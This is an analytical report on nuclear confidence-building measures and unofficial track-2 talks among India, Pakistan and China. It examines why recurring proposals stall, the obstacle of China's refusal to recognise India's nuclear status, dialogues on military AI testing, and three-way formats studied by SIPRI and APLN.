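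Pakistan has since said more about its doctrine, but in speeches in Islamabad rather than in talks with India. Indian officials learned much of what their predecessors had asked for in 2011 when Khalid Kidwai said in 2024 that Pakistan does not have a no-first-use policy. But they can't ask questions through a speech, such as which Indian troop movements Pakistan would take for the start of an invasion.

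### Why the same proposals keep coming back

India puts terrorism first. In its view, attacks by groups based in Pakistan cause the crises, and a risk reduction centre does nothing to stop those attacks. Krepon reported this view in 2010, saying that India did not think nuclear measures were worth much effort because they would not change how Pakistan's security services behaved. Track 2 participants disagree about this too. At the Pugwash meeting, two Indians asked the rapporteur to record that dialogue could be meaningful only if Pakistan stopped terrorism, while most other participants thought talks were urgent regardless.

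Attacks also keep interrupting the work. Bombs went off in Mumbai on 13 July 2011, five days after the Palo Alto meeting ended. Ernie Regehr, who had observed the meeting, worried in *The Mumbai attacks, South Asia's nuclear confrontation, and the "Ottawa Dialogue"* (Disarming Conflict, 2011) that the bombings would undo the progress in official talks. India showed restraint, however, and the expert talks went ahead that December. In January 2013, about a week after the last round of expert talks ended, the two armies exchanged fire on the Line of Control. No round is known to have taken place since.

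Pakistan has its own precondition for negotiating, which is a settlement of Kashmir. It first offered the restraint regime soon after the nuclear tests of 1998 and has kept the offer open, according to The Nation's *Strategic restraint in South Asia*. The early version included measures that the Ottawa Dialogue later recommended, such as keeping warheads apart from missiles. It failed partly because of the Kashmir precondition and partly because American interest faded, according to an account published by the Stimson Center. Pakistan's demand for a conventional balance is just as hard for India to accept, because India would have to limit the forces in which it is stronger.

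China makes a bilateral bargain even harder. When Pakistan brought up conventional forces in December 2012, Indian officials replied that their defence strategy went beyond Pakistan. The Pakistanis said that more than 70% of India's military assets faced them, which the Indians emphatically denied. Both sides could have been partly right, since an army can deploy mostly against one neighbour while its government buys missiles with another in mind. The disagreement remained in April 2025, when the chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs again called for reciprocal nuclear restraint. Dawn (2025) noted that India had consistently dismissed such proposals and named China as its main threat. If India accepted a ban on missile defence or multiple warheads to reassure Pakistan, it would also have to do without them against China, which would have promised nothing in return.

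These objections don't explain why the governments leave even small items undone. Adding cruise missiles to an existing notification agreement would not stop India from deterring China, though it would not settle Kashmir. The Carnegie Endowment remarked in 2016 that South Asia had plenty of good ideas for confidence-building measures, but that India and Pakistan still found it difficult to agree on this one. Members of the Lahore group thought that when one government was not ready to discuss what the other wanted, the other felt it could wait. A minister who signs a modest agreement with the rival country is blamed if an attack follows and gets little credit if the agreement prevents a misunderstanding.

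Dalton (2013), in *Beyond Incrementalism*, describes a cycle in which a crisis pushes India and Pakistan into an agreement, international attention fades, implementation lags, and another crisis undoes the progress. Dalton recommends that leaders take visible political risks, as they did at Lahore, to give officials room to settle the details. The theory fits the record up to 2007 fairly well, but the crises of 2008, 2019 and 2025 did not produce a new nuclear agreement. If even a four-day conflict with missile strikes did not restart the cycle, the two governments' incentives have probably changed, perhaps because both now believe they can fight a short war and stop.

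Organisers have reasons to return to the same list of measures. The measures are familiar, former officials from both sides can endorse most of them without breaking with their governments, and a joint statement gives the funder a visible result. According to the summary of a track-2 meeting in February 2010, before either the Pugwash or the Copenhagen recommendations, the two countries should build on existing ideas and had no need to look for new ones (IPCS, *Building Regional Stability in South Asia*, 2010). The Chaophraya Dialogue still asked for new CBMs on strategic stability in January 2014 (Jinnah Institute). By 2021 so many proposals had accumulated that SIPRI (2021) sorted them by viability.

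A reasonable defence of repeating these proposals is that they need to be ready when the politics change. The Lahore memorandum is the best evidence for this. Officials left most of it alone for five years, then negotiated three measures quickly once their leaders wanted results. But the two governments had agreed to that document. No list from Copenhagen or Palo Alto has the same standing, so officials will be free to start again if relations improve.

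Aizaz Ahmad Chaudhry, who led Pakistan's delegation to New Delhi in December 2012, wrote in July 2026 that ways to defuse tension during crises are urgently needed (Chaudhry 2026, *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?*). Three months before the New Delhi visit, the Lahore group had agreed on one way to do this, proposing that diplomats meet as soon as a crisis begins.

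## Why China and India have no official nuclear talks, and what unofficial ones have done

China and India both promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and their armies face each other along a disputed border, but there is no public record of official talks about each other's nuclear forces. One reason is that China does not accept India as a nuclear-weapon state. Another is that Chinese strategists have seen little to discuss. Unofficial meetings avoid the question of India's status, and a few have covered no first use (NFU), missile defence and military AI.

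### The problem of status

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it tested a bomb in 1964, but India exploded its first device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, too late to qualify. India has never signed the treaty and could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

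According to BASIC's *Engagement without Recognition*, China turns down nuclear talks by citing this treaty definition and the risk that sustained dialogue would make India's arsenal look legitimate. The worry makes some sense, because officials who negotiate over alert levels or missile deployments accept, in practice, that the other side will keep its weapons. India could then point to the talks when seeking equal standing elsewhere, such as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports. In 2008 China went along with an NSG waiver that let India trade in civilian nuclear technology, but it has opposed Indian membership.

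Yang (2016), in *China's Perceptions of India as a Nuclear Weapons Power*, surveyed 51 Chinese academic papers and decades of articles in the People's Daily. For almost 30 years China seldom mentioned India's nuclear programme in public. It did object to the American deal behind the 2008 waiver. The deal made India's programme more legitimate but, as Yang points out, changed neither India's intentions nor the number of nuclear-armed states in Asia. Yang traces the objection to Chinese fears that the United States was bending the non-proliferation rules to build up India as a counterweight, so the dispute over India's nuclear status is partly about American policy.

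India will not attend talks as a lesser party. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that India was "a responsible nuclear weapon State" (News On AIR, 2026), a title China refuses to give it. An Indian government would find it hard to defend a meeting that opened with China saying India was not a nuclear weapon state.

Still, the two governments do discuss arms control. They held their first consultations on disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control in Beijing on 17 April 2015. According to the Embassy of India, Beijing (2015), the talks covered current issues on the international arms control agenda, including export controls. That scope allowed the diplomats to discuss treaties and other countries' weapons without discussing their own. When the two sides met for the fifth round, China was blocking India's entry into the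 Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), according to PTI's *India-China disarmament officials meet amid stalemate over India’s entry into NSG*.

The sixth round took place in New Delhi in June 2019. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, reported that the two sides agreed to continue at regular intervals, and Scroll.in's *India and China hold bilateral dialogue on disarmament and non-proliferation* adds that China invited the Indians to Beijing for the next round. The deadly clash in the Galwan Valley followed a year later. The *India-China Bilateral Brief* that India's Ministry of External Affairs issued in July 2026 lists the contacts that have since resumed but does not include these consultations.

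### Why China sees little need to talk

Even if diplomats could solve the problem of status, China would need a reason to want talks. The best evidence that it lacks one comes from Toby Dalton and Tong Zhao's Carnegie Endowment study of "decoupled deterrence", the pattern in which India reacts to China's build-up but China does not react to India's. They interviewed a dozen Chinese experts in autumn 2019 and reviewed a decade of Chinese publications.

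Part of their explanation is that China's nuclear experts concentrate on the United States and, to a lesser extent, Russia, while its South Asia specialists rarely think about nuclear weapons. Few people in Beijing therefore work on India's arsenal, and they miss connections that seem obvious in New Delhi. Chinese missile defence, for example, gives India a reason to want missiles with several warheads, as Indian experts have written. The Chinese analysts did not make this link. They attributed India's interest in such missiles to prestige and concluded that nothing China did would make much difference.

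This also explains the lack of interest in official talks. If India builds weapons for prestige, Chinese officials can't use talks to calm Indian fears or influence India's decisions. One academic told Dalton and Zhao that "dialogue doesn't matter" for this reason. Others argued that India was not China's peer.

A dozen anonymous interviews can't establish what Chinese military planners think, and an expert in Beijing might not admit to a foreign researcher that India was a worry. But Ashley Tellis, an India specialist at the Carnegie think tank, described the same attitude at a Carnegie event in 2011, when he called Beijing's view of India "neglect, bordering on disdain". One interviewee also acknowledged that some people in decision-making circles always worry, and would argue for a response if the threat from India grew.

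The interviewees were more worried about new "entangled" technologies, which affect nuclear and conventional forces at once. They mentioned cyber interference in nuclear command systems, uncrewed vessels that track missile submarines, and missiles stored in canisters so that crews can move and launch them quickly. All of these could give leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some analysts thought such technologies mattered more for stability than nuclear weapons themselves.

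Dalton and Zhao describe how entanglement could turn a border war into a nuclear crisis. China and India both have shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. If China struck India's Ambala air base, or India struck Chinese missile sites near Korla in Xinjiang, the attacker might be aiming only at conventional forces, but the victim could not be sure and might conclude that the enemy had begun to destroy its nuclear weapons. An NFU pledge would give limited reassurance, because the side under attack would have to decide whether the other side still meant it. Some Chinese experts doubted that India's forces had the ability or the will to tell nuclear sites from conventional ones.

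Many interviewees agreed that Chinese and Indian experts should discuss new technologies and maritime issues in unofficial talks. Some thought India's defence scientists would be good to meet because they influence policy, and others wanted to include Pakistan. One analyst said China ought to have a nuclear dialogue with India but that "Chinese foreign policy currently doesn't permit it". This suggests at least some of the experts who sounded indifferent were following official policy.

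Indian experts pay much more attention to China, but they often rely on second-hand sources. For *Assessing India's Perceptions of China's Nuclear Expansion*, Rajagopalan (2025) interviewed 21 retired Indian officials, officers and scholars, including two former commanders of India's nuclear forces. Almost all relied on published Western estimates, and only a handful could read Chinese. They agreed that China would keep its no-first-use pledge, but many thought it could move to launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles). A false alarm could then lead China to break its pledge unintentionally.

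An older fear among some Indians was that China's pledge did not apply on land that China claims, such as the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh, and that China might use nuclear weapons there against Indian troops. Dalton and Zhao's interviewees called this a complete misperception, but China had never cleared it up with India. Rajagopalan found that the idea was no longer widely held. It faded without official talks, which is some evidence that they are not essential, but a short exchange between officials might have settled it years earlier.

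### The 2011 meeting in Beijing

In June 2011, more than 40 Chinese and Indian military, academic and scientific experts met for two days at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing. Lora Saalman, who moderated the nuclear session, argued that the meeting was needed because existing China-India meetings often avoided contentious issues. Participants discussed such issues at this meeting, and the Carnegie Endowment published a summary that does not name the speakers of most remarks.

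An Indian expert doubted that China's no-first-use (NFU) pledge would hold if an enemy attacked a Chinese nuclear facility with conventional weapons. A Chinese panellist replied that others could verify the pledge from China's small arsenal and its lack of tactical nuclear weapons. The Indian expert answered that China did have tactical weapons, and asked why it kept diversifying its arsenal if the weapons were only for defence. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2011, which weakens the panellist's argument about its size.

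The participants could not agree on basic facts either. An Indian analyst said that Chinese nuclear weapons were aimed at about 60 Indian cities. A Chinese expert denied it, saying that China had fewer than 100 nuclear weapons and had fitted none of them to missiles. The Indian analyst put the total at about 400. Both totals look wrong, because outside experts estimated that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, eight years later. Another Chinese participant told the Indians not to believe reports of China's high-tech weapons, saying that most of the weapons were decoys meant to hide how backward China's defences were.

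The Chinese experts urged India to join the NPT and the treaty banning nuclear tests. The Indians replied that a country's conduct mattered more than its membership of a treaty. So the problem of status came up in the unofficial meeting too, but it did not stop the discussion, because nobody there could grant or refuse recognition. Several Chinese delegates said they were surprised by how sceptical the Indians were of China's intentions, which was probably worth learning given how little thought Chinese experts otherwise gave to India.

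Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Sino-Indian Nuclear Dynamics* (2011) lists the measures that came out of the conference:

- joint declarations on NFU and on not targeting each other
- pledges not to attack nuclear installations
- a regular bilateral forum on strategic issues
- a shared glossary or joint study of nuclear terms
- limits or other confidence-building measures (CBMs) on missile defence, missile launches and deployments

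Two of these resemble earlier measures between India and Pakistan: the 1988 ban on attacking nuclear installations, and a nuclear lexicon that the Ottawa Dialogue had proposed the year before the Beijing meeting. The joint NFU declaration may be the hardest for China to sign, even though both governments had already made the promise separately, because signing it together would describe China and India as nuclear powers of the same kind. A glossary written by scholars would not raise that problem. The participants agreed most readily about civil nuclear energy, where they could compare safety rules and lessons from that year's accident at Fukushima.

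There is little sign that the meeting influenced either government. The official consultations began four years later, but they dealt with the international agenda instead of the bilateral issues the experts had raised. No official seems to have credited the meeting. The closest documented contact between officials and experts came on the day of the first consultations, when the head of the Indian delegation spent part of the afternoon with scholars at the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

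### Unofficial meetings since then

The Beijing conference does not seem to have led to a lasting nuclear channel. In a March 2016 article, which Yang quotes, Tong Zhao argued that the time was right for China-India nuclear talks and referred to the "long-absence of official or track 2 channels" for them. He wrote this less than a year after the first official consultations, which he evidently did not count. An Indian defence magazine describes unofficial talks with China as a regular feature, but this does not show how often they cover nuclear weapons.

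The unofficial contact with the clearest record since Galwan is about military AI. Ravindra Singh Panwar, a retired lieutenant general who served in the Indian Army's signals corps, has taken part in track 2 for four years, according to *Indian experts highlight AI, maritime cooperation with China* (Feng, 2026). He meets Chinese counterparts online every four to six weeks and in person at least twice a year. He therefore began around 2022, in the middle of the border standoff. These meetings are far more frequent than those of the main India-Pakistan series, which take place a few times a year at most.

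Feng does not name the series, but it is probably the dialogue run by INHR, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that works to improve access to the United Nations. The United Service Institution of India's *Mitigation of Risks in AI-Enabled Military Systems* lists Panwar in a small team that steered INHR's track-2 dialogue on military AI among experts from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and India. The Chinese participants include Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at the National Defense University, who was due to appear with Panwar at a public event in Geneva in September 2025. The notice for that event, INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), dates the dialogue to 2018. (The LAWS GGE is the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons at the UN.)

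In December 2024 American, Indian, European and Chinese experts from the dialogue completed a paper on how armed forces should test AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises its 22 recommendations. They include testing a system in conditions close to those in which armed forces will use it, and continuing to test it after deployment. Test plans should also identify errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command and control systems. None of the recommendations deals more directly with nuclear weapons.

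The paper took nearly two years, and it shows that Indian and Chinese experts can work on a detailed text about military AI while their armies are in a standoff. The subject probably helped, because the NPT's cut-off date has no bearing on how an army tests software, and nobody has to reveal where missiles are. Keeping to that subject also means the paper does not cover harder questions, such as what China would do if an Indian AI system began tracking Chinese submarines. It recommends that governments share lessons and publish parts of their testing procedures, but there is no sign that the paper has led China or India to change its procedures.

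| Contact | Type | Subject | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing conference, June 2011 | Track 2, China and India with an American host | NFU, targeting, missile defence | List of measures; no known agreement |
| Disarmament consultations, 2015–19 | Track 1, six rounds | International arms control and export controls | Exchange of views |
| INHR dialogue, from 2018 | Track 2, several countries | Military AI | Paper on testing, 2024 |
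| Xiangshan Forum, September 2026 | State-run conference | AI governance, including nuclear risks | None known |

Official relations between China and India have improved a good deal since October 2024, when they agreed on border patrolling arrangements. In August 2026 they added two military hotline channels and two meeting points for senior commanders, according to Xinhua's *China-India boundary meeting reaches 8-point consensus* (2026). The next month Xi Jinping went to New Delhi, his first trip to India in seven years, according to Hindustan Times' *PM Modi, Xi welcome 'steady progress' in India-China ties at BRICS meet* (2026). But the border is still tense, and in November commanders spent nearly ten days trying to calm the Arunachal Pradesh sector before winter, according to Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026).

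Hotlines between local commanders reduce nuclear risk indirectly, by helping to keep clashes small. They matter more since the Galwan clash, after which India reportedly allowed its soldiers to use firearms near the line. But better relations don't necessarily bring nuclear talks closer. According to Xinhua's *Xi, Modi conduct in-depth exchange of views* (2026), Xi told Narendra Modi in New Delhi that the two countries were partners, not rivals, and that neither threatened the other. A Chinese diplomat who then proposed talks on avoiding nuclear war would be contradicting him.

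### Engagement without recognition

Chiara Cervasio and Rishi Paul, writing for BASIC, suggest that China could discuss nuclear risks with India and state that doing so does not amount to recognition. They take the idea from how governments deal with breakaway territories. The European Union supports Georgia's claim to Abkhazia and South Ossetia but runs confidence-building projects with the people who live there. In Cyprus, the UN and the EU dealt with the unrecognised Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which made peacekeeping and negotiations possible even though the parties never reached a settlement.

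Cervasio and Paul set two conditions for the talks. Both sides would have to agree openly that recognition depends on a state's intent, so that nobody could infer recognition from a meeting between officials. China would also have to avoid treating India as an inferior, as they say the Turkish Cypriots were treated. The talks could start small and later produce, for instance, an agreement on nuclear accidents at sea, where both navies are expanding.

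The proposal answers the legal objection well, because talks cannot change the treaty's cut-off date and China could repeat its position in writing before every meeting. It does less to answer the political objection, since India could still present the talks at home and abroad as proof that China takes the Indian arsenal seriously. The two conditions also conflict. The more clearly China says that India is not a nuclear-weapon state, the more the Indian delegation will feel that China is treating it as an inferior. Northern Cyprus and Abkhazia could accept such treatment because they had few other ways to deal with the outside world, but India is a large power with many partners and can decline to attend.

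China's own diplomacy offers better precedents than Cyprus or Georgia. It held six rounds of arms control consultations with India without recognising it as a nuclear-weapon state. It also holds them with Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), the Chinese and Pakistani delegations discussed the security implications of emerging technologies and AI at a round in Beijing in August 2025. So China does not regard every official conversation about arms control as recognition. Pakistan is a partner, though, and discussing AI with it is much easier for China than discussing missiles with India, which aims some of its own at China.

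The larger weakness of a diplomatic formula is that it gives China no reason to join the talks it makes possible. Cervasio and Paul reasonably argue that two nuclear-armed adversaries have a responsibility to engage, but the Chinese experts whom Dalton and Zhao interviewed mostly thought the danger was small. An Indian nuclear expert quoted in the same study expected Beijing to "see sense in engagement" once India could deploy its weapons more credibly against China. If that is right, talks will come only after the build-up they might have restrained. Entangled technologies are a more promising place to start, since some Chinese experts already worry about them.

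### The Xiangshan Forum and the prospects for talks on AI

The Xiangshan Forum is China's main annual defence conference, which brings foreign officers, officials and scholars to Beijing. Around 2,000 guests attended from 15 to 17 September 2026, and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke at the opening (CNA, *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*, 2026). The programme had four plenary and eight parallel sessions (Feng and Shen, *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, 2026), so most of it was speeches and panels before a large audience, very different from a private meeting of 20 people.

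One of the Indian speakers was Sujan Chinoy, who heads the defence think tank IDSA. Citing experts and policymakers, he said that AI was changing the character of warfare, leaving less time for decisions and creating new vulnerabilities, and called urgently for global norms, according to PTI's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026).

The speech shows that the head of a government-funded Indian institute was willing to raise military AI in Beijing, and New Delhi presumably did not mind. Panwar told Feng that all three Indian defence attachés, who are serving officers, had attended for the first time in recent years, and saw this as one of several steps to improve relations. This is useful evidence of a political opening, but it comes from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in portraying Indian guests as content.

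It is much weaker evidence of any exchange between China and India. Chinoy asked for global norms, not for anything the two countries might do together. Chu (2026), in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, reported for Reuters that other panellists also warned that AI was dangerously shortening the time for decisions. The hosts had been saying similar things.

Xie Siqiang of the Chinese armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences wrote in the military's newspaper on 15 September that AI had a bigger place on the Beijing Xiangshan Forum's agenda than before and that its military uses must stay under human control (*Focus on the 13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, 2026). A foreign guest who calls for norms at such an event is supporting the hosts' message, intentionally or not. A participant in the 2025 forum treated the whole event as strategic messaging by China (*12th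 Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, Modern Diplomacy, 2025).

The conversations around the speeches may have mattered more. Panwar told Feng about discussing AI governance, including risks involving nuclear issues and chemical weapons, with Chinese, American and other delegations at the forum. This is one of the few public indications that Indian and Chinese experts have recently discussed AI and nuclear risk together. The discussion was not bilateral, however, and Feng gives no details of what anyone proposed.

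The AI cooperation under discussion between the Chinese and Indian governments is civilian. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, China proposed that members cooperate on open-source AI. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts saw shared interests with India in applications and digital infrastructure, but said the two countries would first need more political trust. India's July 2026 brief on relations with China does not mention AI.

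The simplest way for China and India to discuss military AI officially would be to revive their disarmament consultations, whose last known round was in 2019. China already discusses AI in its equivalent talks with Pakistan. Reviving the consultations would not require China or India to say anything new about India's nuclear status.

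## Talks that bring China, India and Pakistan together

Many of the nuclear problems that Indians and Pakistanis discuss depend partly on China, which is usually absent from their talks. Since 2008 a few think tanks have therefore invited experts from all three countries to meet. The three governments are not known to have held official nuclear talks together. The unofficial meetings have been infrequent, and the Chinese participants have generally seen the least need for them.

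### Why a two-way format falls short

Analysts often describe the region's arsenals as a chain that runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. Kulkarni (2022), in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, asks whether an Indian force that is "credible" against China can remain "minimum" against Pakistan. It probably can't, because a submarine that India builds to retaliate against Chinese cities can also fire at Pakistani ones, so Pakistani planners have to count it.

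The Hindu's *Building stability in India-Pakistan relations* carries a joint statement from one track-2 meeting whose Indian and Pakistani members wanted a three-way regional nuclear dialogue that included China.

Topychkanov (2021), in *Enhancing South Asian Nuclear Dialogues*, points out that if India told Pakistan more about its forces, the information might reach China. China might worry that whatever it told India would reach the United States, Japan and Australia, India's partners in the Quad security forum. Three-way talks wouldn't remove either concern, but India would get some Chinese information in return for its own.

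At a workshop that Kulkarni summarises, some experts rejected the idea that the three countries form a nuclear triangle. They argued that India and Pakistan have learned to deter each other through 25 years of crises and agreements, while Chinese and Indian nuclear developments are only loosely connected. If so, three-way talks would spend time on the less dangerous relationship.

The workshop didn't settle the argument, perhaps because each side had a different problem in mind. India and Pakistan can run a crisis hotline without China, but India would refuse any limits on missiles or submarines that left it weaker against China.

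### The series that began in Colombo

The Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies (IPCS) in New Delhi ran the earliest known series of these talks, with support from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The series began in Colombo on 6–7 December 2008, less than two weeks after the Mumbai attack. The Sri Lankan research centre that co-hosted the round reported that participants included former diplomats and military officials, and that the agenda drew on new campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons (RCSS 2008). The programme also included a one-day simulation for India and Pakistan only, so the Chinese participants may have missed half of the event.

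The group met again at Fudan University in Shanghai on 8–9 August 2009. Four sessions covered global nuclear trends, threats in Asia, the chances of a cooperative approach to Asian security, and steps towards a safer nuclear future. The fullest account is Sarin's record of a debriefing in New Delhi. All five speakers there were Indian delegates, so the record gives only their view of the meeting.

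They said the three delegations had different ideas of what the meeting was for. The Pakistanis talked almost entirely about India, including its plans for missile defence and its new nuclear submarine. The Indians wanted a broader discussion. Arundhati Ghose, a retired Indian ambassador, said the Chinese apparently saw no reason for these three countries to discuss nuclear issues. Shen Dingli, a professor at Fudan, said the Chinese felt restricted in a group of three because their interests were much wider.

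India's nuclear status came up as well. A Chinese participant said that the countries present were a recognised nuclear-weapon state, a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear weapons, and one in between, which may have meant India. But the Chinese also seemed to be trying out ideas to see how the others would react. One was that China would no longer need nuclear weapons once it became the world's leading economic power, at the end of 2025. (China has instead kept adding warheads.)

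Participants generally agreed that the United States and Russia should take the first steps towards disarmament, a position that required nothing of their own governments. They also seemed to agree that the three countries needed confidence-building measures (CBMs), but they did not discuss which ones. Salman Haidar, another retired Indian ambassador, called the talks "premature" because there was too little common ground. An audience member compared the talks to a play in which all the players kept to their usual parts. Dipankar Banerjee, a retired major general, thought the round could count as a substantial success because serious issues had come up at all.

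Banerjee set a low standard, but China's willingness to send experts was new, because it had previously treated India and Pakistan as nuclear outcasts. A year later, in *Addressing Nuclear Dangers*, Banerjee (2010) claimed only that unofficial dialogues had contributed to "some understanding" of the three countries' nuclear policies.

IPCS's *Review of the Shanghai Meeting and the Future Agenda* (2009) proposed a third round for January 2010, but it isn't clear whether it took place. The next publicly described round was in Dubai. Maleeha Lodhi, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United States, wrote about it in a column that Kashmir Observer republished. The meeting was probably held around the start of 2013, since the column mentions President Obama's cabinet choices for his second term.

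Only people from the three countries took part in the Dubai talks. They discussed Iran, East Asia and global disarmament as well as their own arsenals. They agreed that all three countries kept warheads apart from missiles, and that the resulting delay before any launch made deterrence more stable. They also wanted a commitment to resist an arms race. These positions were more specific than anything the Indians reported from Shanghai, though they mostly endorsed what the governments were already doing. The statement about keeping warheads apart from missiles has since become less accurate, because China, and possibly India, has begun to deploy some warheads in peacetime.

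The participants could not agree on terms such as "minimum credible deterrence", which meant something different to people from each country. Lodhi concluded that a common strategic vocabulary "remains elusive". This matters because all three governments can promise restraint and still add warheads if each measures its minimum against a different adversary.

A Chinese participant in Dubai said that India joining an American-led missile defence system in Asia would significantly affect China's nuclear modernisation. This was probably the most useful remark made there. Chinese experts usually maintain that China doesn't react to India, but this one named an Indian decision that would make it react, which an Indian participant could report at home.

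The Dubai round is the last with a public record, and the organisers do not seem to have explained why the series stopped. Money may have run out, as Lodhi contrasts the meeting with others that had Western sponsors, which could mean that the Nuclear Threat Initiative was no longer paying. Chinese indifference is at least as plausible, given what Ghose and Shen said in Shanghai. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

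### The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and Toda project

Other organisers tried the three-way format. *South Asian Proliferation Dynamics* (Weitz, 2011) describes a September 2011 conference in Phuket, Thailand, on political, economic and security relations among the three countries. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of political, military and diplomatic figures concerned with nuclear risks, discussed the subject in New Delhi in January 2017 (APLN, *South Asia and China Regional Meeting 2017*, 2017).

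At its next regional meeting, in Colombo in February 2018, the network discussed how to begin. APLN (2018) recommended encouraging a nuclear dialogue between China and India, and trying to bring in Pakistan if that succeeded. This order makes sense because India and Pakistan already have nuclear agreements, while China and India have none. But it means that nothing can start until China agrees to talk. The participants also discussed an earlier Brookings Institution study of the strategic chain, which had included only recommendations that nobody opposed and so had made few.

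In 2021 APLN and the Tokyo-based Toda Peace Institute began a larger project on what they called the nuclear trilemma. Khan (2021) observes in *Trilateral Strategic Confidence Building Measures in Southern Asia* that much has been written about each of India's two rivalries, but the three-way relationship has been neglected. Thakur, Shetty and Sidhu (2022) introduce nine of the project's commissioned papers in *China India Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma and the Imperative of Risk Reduction Measures*.

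The project's online workshop on 18 and 21 February 2022 had 16 participants, including APLN staff. Only two worked at institutions in China. One was Shen Dingli, who in 2009 had considered a three-country group too restrictive.

People who were willing to discuss the three-way rivalry still disagreed about what drives it. Bashir (2022), a former Pakistani foreign secretary who took part, described India's nuclear and military modernisation as "status driven" and said its defence partnership with the United States had worsened its relations with China. The first claim is close to the Chinese view that India builds weapons for prestige. Sood (2022), a former Indian envoy on non-proliferation, argued that nuclear rivalries between pairs of states had given way to trilemmas and chains linking three or more states.

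Kulkarni's report on the workshop recommends that the three governments start by formalising their low alert levels. It also proposes a three-way agreement to prevent incidents at sea, and joint work on guidelines for technologies such as cyber weapons and lethal autonomous weapons. Officials could hold three-way meetings alongside international events.

The boldest recommendation is that China and India sign a no-first-use (NFU) agreement, and that China then help persuade Pakistan to discuss a three-way version. China would have to accept India's nuclear status and press its partner Pakistan to consider giving up first use, and it is hard to see what China would gain.

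The project's participants met in person in Kathmandu on 23–25 November 2022. According to APLN's *Managing Strategic Risks in Asia and the Pacific*, the 26 people present included former officials, military figures and scholars from the three countries and six others. They thought emerging technologies offered "a window of opportunity" for conversation among India, Pakistan and China. In their view, some uses of AI and some early-warning systems might stabilise deterrence, while cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons could undermine it. They also thought India and Pakistan could agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other.

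Participants proposed much less for three countries than for two. For India and Pakistan they suggested a no-war pact, talks between the two militaries and wider notice of missile tests. The ideas for a larger group included maritime security talks, a forum for reporting civilian nuclear accidents, joint research, and exchanges between the three countries' nuclear training centres, but none would limit nuclear weapons. One suggestion was to use the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, which China doesn't belong to. Participants also wanted Asian funding for Asian solutions, although foreigners have paid for most of the region's dialogues so far.

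No government is known to have adopted any of the project's three-way proposals.

### Who wants three-way talks

The best evidence on who wants three-way talks comes from SIPRI's *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (Saalman and Topychkanov, 2021). It draws on 119 interviews in mid-2020 with 49 Chinese, 33 Indian, 20 American, 10 Pakistani and 7 Russian experts. The Pakistani and Russian groups are too small to support much generalisation. The Chinese group is four times the size of the one in the Carnegie Endowment's study of "decoupled deterrence".

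Most of the Chinese experts treated nuclear escalation as a problem between India and Pakistan, and those who mentioned the China-India border thought the two sides could control any tension there. But when they discussed technology, they paid most attention to Indian missiles and submarines that could threaten China. One said the K-4, a submarine-launched missile whose range could in theory cover all of Asia, made neighbouring countries "very worried". Chinese experts may therefore take India's arsenal more seriously than their general statements suggest.

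SIPRI then held workshops to collect proposals. In *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, Saalman and Topychkanov (2021) found that Indian, Pakistani and Russian experts were more willing than Chinese ones to support talks among three or more countries. Indian experts complained that outsiders focused too narrowly on India and Pakistan. Chinese experts largely opposed three-way talks, saying China would have to take sides and acknowledge both neighbours as nuclear-weapon states.

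Pakistani experts mostly made proposals about India. One wanted more openness among five nuclear powers but said that India and Pakistan would have to build trust first. Topychkanov writes in a separate paper that China and Pakistan don't see their relations with India as triangular, which makes official three-way talks unlikely.

A few Chinese experts were more open. One suggested unofficial talks with India and wider discussions in other forums, possibly even the Quad, which many in China see as an attempt to contain their country. Another Chinese proposal was for all three countries to formalise their low alert levels.

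Saalman and Topychkanov sorted the proposals into three groups by viability, without ranking them inside each group. The main ones were:

| Viability | Proposals |
|---|---|
| More viable | China-India nuclear dialogues; exercises based on generic crises; a forum for the five recognised nuclear powers plus India and Pakistan; India-Pakistan notice of nuclear accidents at sea; multilateral talks on space; multilateral consultations on AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear risk |
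| Moderately viable | Three-way nuclear dialogues; a three-way declaration on low alert; three-way talks on dual-capable missiles; a China-India NFU pact; a regional risk reduction centre; better India-Pakistan hotlines and notifications |
| Less viable | An India-Pakistan NFU pact; exercises based on real crises; a ban on tactical nuclear weapons; a ban on multiple warheads for medium- and intermediate-range missiles; sanctuaries for missile submarines |

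AI consultations rank above three-way nuclear talks partly because experts had already discussed AI in track 2. The ranking is therefore a better guide to what people will discuss than to what governments will do, since a subject can count as viable because retired officials have discussed it for years, even if their talks had no effect on policy.

Three-way talks are in the middle group because China doesn't want to be caught between India and Pakistan. Saalman and Topychkanov suggest starting with track 2 and adding the United States, Russia or both. This makes some sense because it would give China its own reason to attend. But a larger group could easily spend its time on American missile defence and never get to Kashmir or the Himalayan border.

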